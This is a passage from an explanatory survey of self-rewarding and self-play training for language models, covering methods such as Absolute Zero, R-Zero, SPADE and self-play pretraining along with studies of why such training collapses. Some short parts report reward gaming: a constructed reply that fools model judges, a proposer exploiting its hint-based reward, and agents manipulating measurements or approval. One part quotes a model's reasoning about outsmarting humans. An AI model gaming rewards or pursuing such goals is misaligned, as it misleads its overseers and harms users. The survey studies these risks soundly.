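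To keep answers from growing longer, this method chooses the shortest answer with a score near the top as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the loser. Over four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while its answers stayed at around 2,000 characters. Self-rewarding training with the same length rule reached 35.5% and had almost stopped improving by the fourth round.

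Later variants bring in more outside help or narrow the task. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a mathematical solution, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. In comparison runs for *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the judging examples, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with an existing choice between two answers. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) trains a judge with fine-tuning and then DPO, and uses it to reward other models. The paper describes continuous improvement through self-rewarding as still in progress.

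### Language Self-Play

At Meta, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, also removed the supply of prompts. One model plays both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a prompt q, the solver writes several answers, and a preference model gives each answer a reward R. If V(q) is the average reward for that prompt, then

solver's advantage = R − V(q)

proposer's advantage = average of V over all prompts − V(q)

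If the solver's average rewards on three prompts are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the proposer's advantages are −0.3, 0 and +0.3, so the proposer learns to write prompts that the solver answers badly. A penalty for moving away from the original model discourages the proposer from writing gibberish.

This zero-sum version sometimes failed. With one preference model, the solver learned to answer most prompts in Python code, whether or not code was useful. Kuba and colleagues then had a fixed copy of the original model score each exchange on seven criteria, including whether the prompt was clear and the answer helpful. They added this score to both players' rewards, so the game was no longer zero-sum and the proposer no longer gained by writing bad prompts.

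*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* compares trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the untrained model, using GPT-4o as the judge. Ties count separately, so an untrained copy would win a third of comparisons. Language Self-Play won 40.6%, the zero-sum version 40.1%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts 40.9%. These differences are too small to rank the methods on a test of 805 prompts. Applying Language Self-Play after ordinary reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 43.1%, with large gains on open-ended conversation and a loss on prompts typical of chatbot users. The paper's 2026 conference abstract adds tests in mathematics and coding.

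The method needs no prompts, but it still relies on preferences. The main experiments used Skywork-Reward-V2, a preference model trained on data that people and AI systems had curated together. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of this model's judgements limits the result when no checkable answer exists. One of their sample answers, written after 1,000 training steps, gives the water pressure at a depth of 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, when the correct figure is about 11 times. Neither reward included a check on such facts.

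### Where human judgement remains

The methods differ in what they ask of people and in who judged the results.

| Method | What it does without | Where human judgement enters | Main test of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Human labels for harmlessness | Written principles, sample judgements and human labels for helpfulness | Crowdworkers' comparisons |
| SPIN, T-SPIN and IRIS | All preference labels | The choice of demonstrations, which an OpenAI model wrote in these experiments | Mostly questions with known answers |
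| Self-rewarding | Human labels on new answers | Demonstrations, human rankings behind the judging examples, and scoring criteria | GPT-4, with a small human check |
| Meta-rewarding | Human labels on new answers and judgements | A starting model already tuned to follow instructions, the same human rankings, and scoring criteria | GPT-4 |
| Language Self-Play | Prompts and new preference labels | An instruction-tuned starting model, a preference model and scoring criteria | GPT-4o |

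People also chose the benchmarks, which determine what counts as progress. A method that makes a model better at conversation but worse at mathematics looks successful on a test made up mostly of conversation.

### Can a model correct its own standard?

The argument that self-play cannot replace outside judgement has five steps:

1. Self-play improves a player only if something identifies its better attempts.
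2. In Go, the rules do this.
3. No rule settles whether an answer is helpful or honest, so someone or something has to judge it.
4. If the model is the only judge, its verdicts depend on what it has already learned.
5. Training can therefore bring its answers closer to the standard it already holds, but cannot correct that standard.

The conclusion is easiest to see when a model's reward for an answer is simply how probable it finds that answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop of this kind, with log π_t(y) as the reward. In its simplest form, an exact round of training gives

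π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)²

If the model chooses the right answer from two options 60% of the time, three rounds raise this to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If it starts at 40%, the same rounds lower it to 31%, then 16%, then 4%. The loop makes the model more consistent, whether or not its usual answer is right. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own other answers carries a similar risk of collapse.

One explanation for why self-rewarding works is that judging an answer is easier than writing one. A model that writes one excellent answer in four attempts can improve a great deal if it can pick that answer out. Yuan and colleagues' results support this, since their model improved at most kinds of request. Its win rate did not improve in mathematics and logical reasoning, where finding the error in a solution may be as hard as avoiding it. The researchers concluded that training mainly helped the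 model make better use of knowledge it already had. The model's ability to judge answers still limits how much it can improve.

Another reply is that pretraining data already contains human values. People have written a great deal about honesty, kindness and good advice, so a model may only need to be told which standard to apply. Bai and colleagues found evidence for this using 438 pairs of answers that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Large pretrained models that reasoned before choosing an answer did nearly as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and performance was still improving with model size.

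However, pretraining text contains many incompatible standards, and a small change in the instructions can lead the model to apply a different one. Yuan and colleagues had the same model score answers using two different prompts. Its scores agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time with one prompt and 26.6% with the other, and they needed the human rankings to know which prompt to use. If pretraining supplies the values, people can do much less labelling, but they still have to choose a standard and check that the model applies it.

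A model can become a better judge without new human judgements. Yuan and colleagues' model gained 3 points of agreement with people during self-training, probably because it got better at following the scoring instructions. Such training can reduce careless mistakes, but it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes consistently, both when it writes and when it judges.

### Faults of model judges

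Model judges make consistent mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on their 150 misleading cases, 50 each for length, formatting and tone. The table shows how often four of the general-purpose models chose the better answer, first without guidance and then with written criteria.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone | Average | Average with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 24% | 40% | 48% | 37% | 64% |
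| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 28% | 50% | 36% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62% | 50% | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% | 46% | 48% | 50% | 84% |

Style led DeepSeek-V3.2 to choose the worse answer in 64% of these cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Taking a majority vote over many of its judgements would not remove an error like this. Written criteria raised its accuracy from 36% to 75%, but they also bring in judgement from outside the loop, since whoever writes them decides what a good answer must contain.

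Model judges also favour their own output and that of related models. Li and colleagues, cited by Tsai and colleagues, report an average bias score of about 24% when the same model generated the student models' training data and judged their answers, and 3 to 9% when the generator and judge were different models from the same family. This bias matters less inside a self-rewarding loop, where all the competing answers come from one model, than in a benchmark that compares different models.

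A more basic weakness of benchmarks with model judges is that they can give high scores to replies that ignore the prompt. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which a program gave the same specially constructed reply to every prompt in AlpacaEval 2.0. The program reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, more than twice meta-rewarding's best score there. Ordinary training is unlikely to find such a reply, but a rising win rate is weak evidence of better answers unless people check some of the answers.

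### Human and AI labels compared

Few experiments compare human and AI labels directly. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues that found the two about equally effective for reinforcement learning. Constitutional AI did better with AI labels for harmlessness, though the change in instructions favoured them. Meta-rewarding slightly outscored SPPO from the same starting model, 39.4% to 38.8%, although SPPO's judge was trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 preferences. GPT-4 judged that comparison, so it does not show which model people would prefer.

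An improvement after training on AI labels may also have little to do with the labels. Tsai and colleagues describe work by Sharma and colleagues in which much of the apparent benefit arose because the judge was a stronger model than the one that wrote the demonstrations. Fine-tuning directly on GPT-4's answers worked better than the AI-feedback methods Sharma and colleagues studied. A fair test would therefore use demonstrations from a model as strong as the judge.

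The evidence for AI labels is strongest when people can write the standard down and a model has to apply it many thousands of times, as with Anthropic's principles on harm. AI labels also make the standard easier to change. Human labels are more useful for choosing between standards and for finding a model's consistent labelling errors, which more labels from the same model would repeat. A model can check that a condolence letter names the person who died and avoids clichés, but only readers can say whether it comforts them.

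## Language models that write their own training problems (2017 to 2026)

A language model can write both the exercises it trains on and the answers. If a program can check the answers, the training needs no preference labels, but the exercises have to stay at the right difficulty as the model improves. Researchers first studied that problem in 2017 with simple simulated agents. Since 2025 they have applied the same idea to language models that write puzzles, theorems and software bugs, and in 2026 they also applied it to small models that start from random weights.

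### Alice and Bob

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two versions of an agent, called Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and then stops. In one version of the game, Bob has to undo what she did. In the other, the environment resets and Bob has to reach the state in which she stopped. In a maze, for instance, Alice might turn off a light and open a door. Their rewards are

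Bob's reward = −γ × t_B

Alice's reward = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps each takes and γ sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps that were left when Alice stopped. The table shows some outcomes with γ at 1 and a limit of 30 steps.

| Alice's steps | Bob's result | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Succeeds in 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 | Succeeds in 12 | 7 | −12 |
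| 5 | Fails | 20 | −25 |
| 12 | Fails | 6 | −18 |

Alice earns most from the shortest task that Bob can't do. Once he has learned it, she has to find a slightly harder one.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a small, predictable world, Bob at equilibrium takes the fastest route between any two states. Alice earns a reward only when Bob is slower than she is on a task. Bob could then improve by matching her speed, so at equilibrium she must earn nothing. But if Bob were slower than the fastest route on some task, Alice could set that task, take the fastest route herself and earn a reward, so no such task can remain.

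In a corridor with 25 positions, Bob eventually learned as well as an agent with a carefully tuned bonus for visiting new places. A version of Alice that moved at random helped at first but later held Bob back, because she never set long journeys. In a maze with a light switch and a locked door, practice with Alice helped Bob learn to reach a flag in far fewer attempts. That count leaves out the practice with Alice, because it used no outside reward.

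Alice performs each task before setting it, so in a resettable environment Bob can always do it too. A language model, however, can easily write a question that has no answer, or supply a wrong answer, so most later systems add a verifier.

### How hard a problem should be

A problem that the solver always gets right teaches it little, and one that it always gets wrong gives it no success to reinforce. Proposers therefore usually earn most for problems in between. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have the solver attempt each problem several times and find its success rate s. The proposer's reward is

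0 if s is 0 or 1, and otherwise 1 − s

A problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a different rule:

1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

Here p is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer. The reward is highest when half of them match.

| Correct answers (Absolute Zero) or matching answers (R-Zero), out of 8 | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
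|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cannot occur |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for problems the solver rarely gets right, including those it solves only by a lucky guess. R-Zero gives little reward when the solver's answers are widely scattered, which often means the question is unclear.

The two rules also measure different things. Suppose that in eight attempts a solver gives the same wrong answer four times, the right answer twice and two other wrong answers. Absolute Zero finds the right answer independently, so its proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the solver gets credit only for the two correct attempts. R-Zero's proposer receives the full reward of 1, and the solver then trains towards the wrong answer.

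### Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues used the Python programming language as the verifier. One model plays both proposer and solver, and every problem involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest. Take a program that adds up the even numbers in a list:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input [1, 2, 4] and predicts the output, 6.
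- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 6 and has to find an input. The list [6] is as good as [1, 2, 4], because Python runs the program on the solver's input and compares only the outputs.
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests this program on further examples that the solver hasn't seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer is shown a few of its earlier problems and instructed to write something different. It then writes a program and an input. Python runs the program to obtain the output, so the proposer never has to work out the output itself. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs on two runs. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.

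The process began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training used a separate average reward for each of the six combinations of role and problem type, much as SPIRAL later kept a separate baseline for each of the two players in a game.

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems, and compared the results with those of models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on curated problems. The table gives some of the average scores.

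| Model | Starting model | Curated problems | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | – | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, untrained | – | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
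| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

When both methods started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems scored 1.8 points higher overall than the Absolute Zero model. The best Absolute Zero model beat the best model trained on curated problems by the same margin, but the two had different starting models. More strikingly, practice on code puzzles raised mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points, though some of the mathematics tests are so small that one extra correct answer adds more than three points.

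Most of the improvement came without training the proposer. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both, so training the proposer accounted for 1.4 of the 7 points gained. Not showing the proposer earlier problems lowered the score to 43.8, and using only deduction problems lowered it to 43.3. Variety in the problems seems to have mattered more than training the proposer.

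Stronger starting models gained more. The coding model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, while the one with 14 billion gained more than 13. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than it had gained from curated mathematics problems in another project.

The Llama run also produced some reasoning that troubled Zhao and colleagues, who called it an "uh-oh moment". In one solution, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This is weak evidence that a small model has such an aim, but the reward did not discourage such statements because Python checked only the format and the answers. Zhao and colleagues concluded that systems that write their own problems still need human oversight.

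### R-Zero and majority votes

R-Zero replaces Python with a vote, which allows it to use ordinary mathematics questions. It trains two copies of a model separately, one as proposer and one as solver. In each round:

1. The proposer trains on the reward above, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
2. It writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
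3. The most common answer becomes the label. The system keeps questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.
4. The solver trains to give the labelled answer.

After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven sets of mathematics problems rose from 42.6 to 49.1. With an untrained proposer, the average was 45.0, so training the proposer contributed more here than in Absolute Zero. Huang and colleagues report an average of 46.4 for Absolute Zero with the same model.

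The labels became less reliable as the questions became harder. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 questions from each round and treated its answers as correct. By that standard, 79% of the labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In a fourth round, the model's average mathematics score fell to 46.5.

### Theorems, documents and software

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, trained a model to write mathematical conjectures and prove them in Lean or Isabelle. A computer can check every step of a proof in these languages, so verification is as strict as with Python. They wanted to improve on the usual method, in which a model attempts a fixed list of theorems and trains on its successful proofs. Once the model has proved the easier theorems, nearly all its further attempts fail and give it nothing to train on. In one of their runs, only 131 of 2.5 million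 attempts at the unproved theorems succeeded.

STP gives the proposer a known theorem, its proof and a smaller result that the proof uses. The proposer then writes a related conjecture. The proposer is trained on earlier conjectures that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, as long as the proof used the smaller result. Dong and Ma also discard conjectures that are long compared with their proofs, since a model can make a statement complicated without making it interesting. To keep the conjectures from concentrating on one topic, they give more weight to those that resemble theorems not yet proved.

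The solver proved at least 47% of the conjectures, so it had many more successes to learn from. By the end of training, STP had proved 28.5% of the about 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with the previous best of 13.2%. STP trained on these statements, so 28.5% is the share it proved during training, and the earlier system used a different model. A fairer comparison in Isabelle started both methods from the same partly trained models, and STP again improved faster.

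Players in a board game compete, but *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes the relationship between proposer and solver as cooperative, because the proposer succeeds by finding conjectures that the solver can only just prove. It also contrasts STP with Minimo, an earlier system that learned to prove theorems from scratch in a more restricted setting. Self-Guided Self-Play, a 2026 method, adds a fixed model that scores the conjectures.

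*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes SPICE as a method that takes passages from a large collection of documents and writes questions whose answers are in the text. The solver has to answer without the document, so the proposer has information that the solver lacks. Two copies of a model working from memory would know the same things and share the same mistakes. The paper also adds a small number of human-written examples to R-Zero to guide the proposer.

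*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* introduced Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), which applies the idea to existing software. One model plants bugs in real programs and then learns to repair them. It defines each bug by a set of tests that the repaired program must pass, so nobody has to describe the fault in writing. The programs were written by people and are far more varied than Absolute Zero's short puzzles. A summary on the website Papernotes reports that SSR gained 10.4 and 7.8 points on two benchmarks of software repair and beat training on problems and tests prepared by people.

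### SPADE

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes whole environments instead of single questions. An environment is a Python program that keeps track of a situation, responds to each action and calculates the reward. A simple one might choose a secret five-letter word, give the solver six guesses and report after each guess which letters were right. The proposer draws on documents and a record of its earlier environments.

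It also writes a hint for each environment. The solver plays both with and without the hint, and the proposer's reward is

average reward with the hint − average reward without it

If the solver succeeds in seven of eight attempts with the hint and two of eight without it, the proposer's reward is 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625. The reward is zero if the environment is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if the solver always completes it without the hint. Like Alice's demonstration, the hint gives evidence that a hard task is possible.

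In principle, a proposer could still exploit this measure. An environment whose answer is a random ten-digit number, with that number as the hint, would score close to the maximum and teach the solver nothing. The proposer also writes the code that scores the solver, so a mistake in that code could reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues check that each environment runs, and their training procedure includes safeguards against reward hacking.

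With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks than the best method with a fixed set of environments. On two tests of software tool use, it gained 5.7 and 13.9 points. These results are some of the better evidence that self-written problems can help models larger than those in most of these experiments. Liu and colleagues were also responding to cost, citing reports that major laboratories were considering spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments.

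### Pretraining without natural data

All these systems began with a model trained on an enormous amount of human text. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested whether self-play could teach anything useful to a model with random weights. Their proposer, called the generator, writes computer programs. A second network, the learner, tries to predict the programs' output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time.

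The programs run on a minimal universal Turing machine, a very simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation. Its basic language has eight instructions, and the researchers added ten shortcuts. For example, the program `+[.++]` sets a number to 1, then repeatedly outputs it and adds 2, producing 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The machine can run any string of instructions and stops after a limited amount of output, so even a generator that writes at random produces training data. Programs can also read random bytes, so one program can produce many different sequences.

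In each round, the generator writes a batch of programs. The system adds altered copies of successful programs and some programs from earlier rounds, then runs them all. The learner trains on their output as a language model trains on text, and the generator trains by reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the generator from moving too far from a distribution that picks instructions at random and favours short programs.

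Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, as other self-play systems reward hard problems. But a program can make its output as hard to predict as it likes by inserting random bytes, from which there is nothing to learn. Their reward instead measures whether a sequence would continue the learner's recent progress:

reward = |Σ_j P_j × g_j × d_j|

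The sum covers all the learner's weights. For weight j, g_j is the gradient of the prediction error on the new sequence, and d_j is the difference between the weight's value halfway through training so far and its value now. P_j adjusts for the size of the training algorithm's steps for that weight.

Suppose the learner has only two weights, with d at 0.4 and 0.1, and every P is 1.

| Program's output | Gradient | Reward |
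|---|---|---|
| A new pattern related to earlier ones | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.22 |
| Random bytes | 0.1, −0.4 | 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0 |
| A pattern already mastered | 0, 0 | 0 |

Random bytes can produce a large gradient, but there is no reason for it to line up with the direction in which the learner has been improving. The match is exactly zero in this example, but it rarely will be in a model with millions of weights. Cowsik and colleagues chose this reward after trying several others on a small scale, so its success doesn't confirm a prediction made in advance.

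### Text, images and DNA

The researchers then measured how well the learner predicted natural data that it had never trained on. As computation C increased, the error L on each kind of data roughly followed

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is a floor that the error approaches, A is a constant and the exponent α determines how fast it gets there. The table compares the exponents with published ones for models trained directly on each kind of data. The last column shows how much of the error above the floor disappears when computation increases tenfold.

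| Data | Self-play exponent | Published exponents | Reduction from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 | 25% |
| Small images | 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 | 28% |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 63% |

Self-play may have larger exponents and still predict text worse than training on text does. The floor is higher for a learner that has never seen the data, so it may approach a worse result more quickly. Cowsik and colleagues treat DNA as an exception to the general pattern. The exponents also depend on details, since storing the same images with their colours in a different order gave 0.066 instead of 0.145.

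Self-play contributed something beyond access to a very large space of programs. The learner improved much more slowly when its programs came from the original random distribution throughout training. The trained generator found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. Small new learners also did better on text, images and audio when they trained on programs that the generator produced later in its development.

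Another comparison used sequences from artificial grammars that people had designed to resemble the structure of language. These sequences worked better than self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech. The self-play learner could also pick up simple rules, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, from examples in its input without further training.

At each model size, Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate and batch size by measuring the error on natural data, specifically web text and DNA. The learner never trained on this data, but two of the three results in the table are for the same kinds of data. They tuned the random-program baseline the same way, so the tuning doesn't explain its slower progress.

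All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, while Absolute Zero's main models had nearly 300 times as many. Cowsik and colleagues suggest using self-play to prepare a model for natural data, not to replace that data, because programs can teach a model to recognize copying, counting or nested patterns but not facts such as the capital of France. A model that had already trained on programs needed 421 million bytes of image data to finish learning, compared with 588 million for one starting from random weights. For audio, the figures were 320 million and 496 million. These figures don't count the self-play itself, and the difference in final accuracy was small.

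### What "zero data" means

The phrase "zero data" has several meanings in these papers. Absolute Zero and R-Zero were given no collection of training problems, but their starting models had already learned mathematics and programming from human text. The table shows which human input each system still used.

| System | Starting model | Human material during self-play | What determines the right answer |
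|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained on text | One trivial program | Python |
| R-Zero | Pretrained on text | None | The solver's majority vote |
| STP | Pretrained, then trained on human proofs | Theorem statements | Lean or Isabelle |
| SPICE | Pretrained on text | Documents | The source document |
| SSR | A language model | Existing software | Tests that the model writes |
| SPADE | Pretrained on text | Documents | Code that the model writes |
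| Self-play pretraining | Random weights | None, except to choose settings | The program's actual output |

Only the last system started from random weights, as AlphaZero did. For the others, a rise in a test score may partly reflect better use of the text the model had already been trained on. People also wrote the instructions for each role, designed the rewards and chose the benchmarks.

### Learning from experience

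Zhao and colleagues presented Absolute Zero as an early step into what David Silver and Richard Sutton call the era of experience. In their 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that human data is running out as a source of progress and that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people know. They want agents to act over long periods and learn from the results. Rewards could come from measurements such as a person's heart rate or exam results, and the user would choose the goal and give feedback. In 2026 Silver launched a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach.

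Critics ask where a suitable reward would come from. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2025 that an agent trained on measurements and approval could learn to manipulate them instead of helping the user. This problem hardly arises in Absolute Zero's puzzles, because the program's output is exactly what the solver has to predict, whereas a measurement such as heart rate is only a rough sign of health. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of R-Zero, which needs questions with definite answers and so does not yet extend to creative writing or conversation.

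Mathematics has such answers, and by late 2026 leading AI models were solving some of its most famous problems. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample takes very little time to check. In November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In early 2025, Dong and Ma's final model had proved eight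 of 644 problems based on a university mathematics competition, with 3,200 attempts at each.

Self-play should not be credited with this difference, because models had also become much larger and developers had many other ways to train them. Measuring self-play's contribution would require training the same large model with and without self-written problems, as Dong and Ma did on a small scale in Isabelle.

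## Why training on self-made tasks stops helping (2024 to 2026)

Language models that train on their own problems or answers usually improve quickly for a few rounds, then level off or get worse. In a typical example from Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained repeatedly on problems labelled with its own answers, and its average score on mathematics tests rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round. Further rounds added little or lowered the score. R-Zero, which takes its labels from majority votes, also peaks in the third round. When Li, Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for ten rounds in *Questioning the Questions* (2026), the model finished 11.6 points below where it started.

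Such a decline can have several causes. The reward may measure agreement instead of truth. The proposer may repeat itself, or find useless problems that earn a high reward. The solver may also become so predictable that the proposer can learn nothing more from it.

### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own answers only if it is better at picking out good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage as

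gap = accuracy of the answers the model prefers − accuracy of all its answers

If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 70% of those that pass its own check are right, training on the answers that pass can raise accuracy by about 10 points. After that, accuracy can rise further only if the answers that pass are again right more often than the model's answers overall.

In Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap on school mathematics problems shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the large models as in the small ones. Over the same rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts but less likely when given many. It had stopped producing some rare correct answers, perhaps because it failed to grade them as correct.

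The gap also depends on the task. On factual questions it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model tested, since checking an answer requires the same facts as producing it. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest models benefited from checking their own solutions. On mathematics problems, the gap relative to the room for improvement grew with pretraining computation, so newer models may start with a larger one.

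### Rewards for agreement

A model can learn from a majority vote over its own answers without a separate judge, because its most common answer is often more accurate than its average answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports this for three sets of test problems. Training towards the majority shrinks this advantage, and once every answer matches the majority, the vote is no more accurate than a single attempt.

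He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that a model rewarded for giving its majority answer ends up always giving the answer that had the first majority, provided that the majority never changes and each update increases its share. An exact round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant, which strengthens the answer whether or not it is right. Rewarding a model for its most probable answers has the same effect.

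Their experiments showed the same tendency. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and at first rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. Other rewards based on the model's confidence also failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, and rewarding low average uncertainty made the model repeat itself.

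Training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse in 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. When He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was nearly always wrong, its scores on other mathematics tests still rose. The wrong answers are unlikely to have taught it any mathematics, so the training probably made it more reliable at using abilities it already had.

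More varied sampling can help, but it doesn't solve the underlying problem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (November 2026) reports that encouraging exploration can keep more correct answers among the model's samples. The paper offers no way to correct a wrong majority or repair a collapsed model.

He and colleagues had more success with Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are easy to check with simple arithmetic. Models that judged their own solutions kept improving, although their judgements became temporarily less accurate around step 200. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts the researchers tried, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

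### Invalid and repeated questions

R-Zero's questions get worse over successive rounds, as do its labels. Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check 200 questions from each of five rounds. The share of valid questions, meaning those with no missing conditions or contradictions, fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. R-Zero's filter made the problem worse, and only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. The filter keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly agree, which can easily happen when a question is badly posed.

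To test whether invalid questions do harm, the researchers trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version contained 507 invalid questions, and in the other GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them. The model scored 46.5 after training on the version with invalid questions and 49.9 after training on the repaired version.

The questions also became repetitive. In the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of 200 questions. R-Zero penalizes questions that share wording with many others in the same batch, but its measure of shared wording split the most common type into 22 groups, each small enough that the penalty was also small.

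Three methods use different measures of novelty:

- Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, have a coding model turn each question into a short program that solves it, then compare the programs. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels can produce nearly the same program. The proposer pays a penalty for resembling questions from earlier rounds as well as the current one.
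- *OCNR* describes a detector that learns which problems the solver has already trained on, using the solver's internal representations. The proposer loses reward for writing similar ones.
- R-Quest, the method from *Questioning the Questions*, compares each new question with eight others and rejects it if any has the same structure. If 10% of the other questions are of the same type, a question has a 43% chance of passing. At 30%, the chance is only 6%. The solver also learns to reject invalid questions.

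R-Diverse reports an average mathematics score of 52.6 after five rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base, 3.5 points above R-Zero. In R-Quest's tests with the same starting model, R-Diverse's best score over five rounds was only 0.7 points above R-Zero's, compared with 0.5 for OCNR and 2.5 for R-Quest itself. R-Quest was still improving slightly in its tenth round, but an outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had labelled the examples that taught its solver to recognize invalid questions.

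### A controlled test of filters and rewards

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated two safeguards that many systems combine, a filter on the tasks and a trustworthy reward for the answers. Qwen3-4B-Base both wrote and solved deduction problems of the kind used in Absolute Zero, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. As in Absolute Zero, the filter admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, any correctly formatted response could enter the pool.

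The solver received one of two rewards. The grounded reward was 1 for matching Python's output and 0 otherwise. The self-consistency reward was the share of the solver's 16 answers that matched the one being scored. If 12 answers agreed, each earned 0.75, even if they were wrong. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate. Pu and colleagues measured that success against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

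They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. The table gives the final accuracy for the seven configurations they ran. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 in the toy language.

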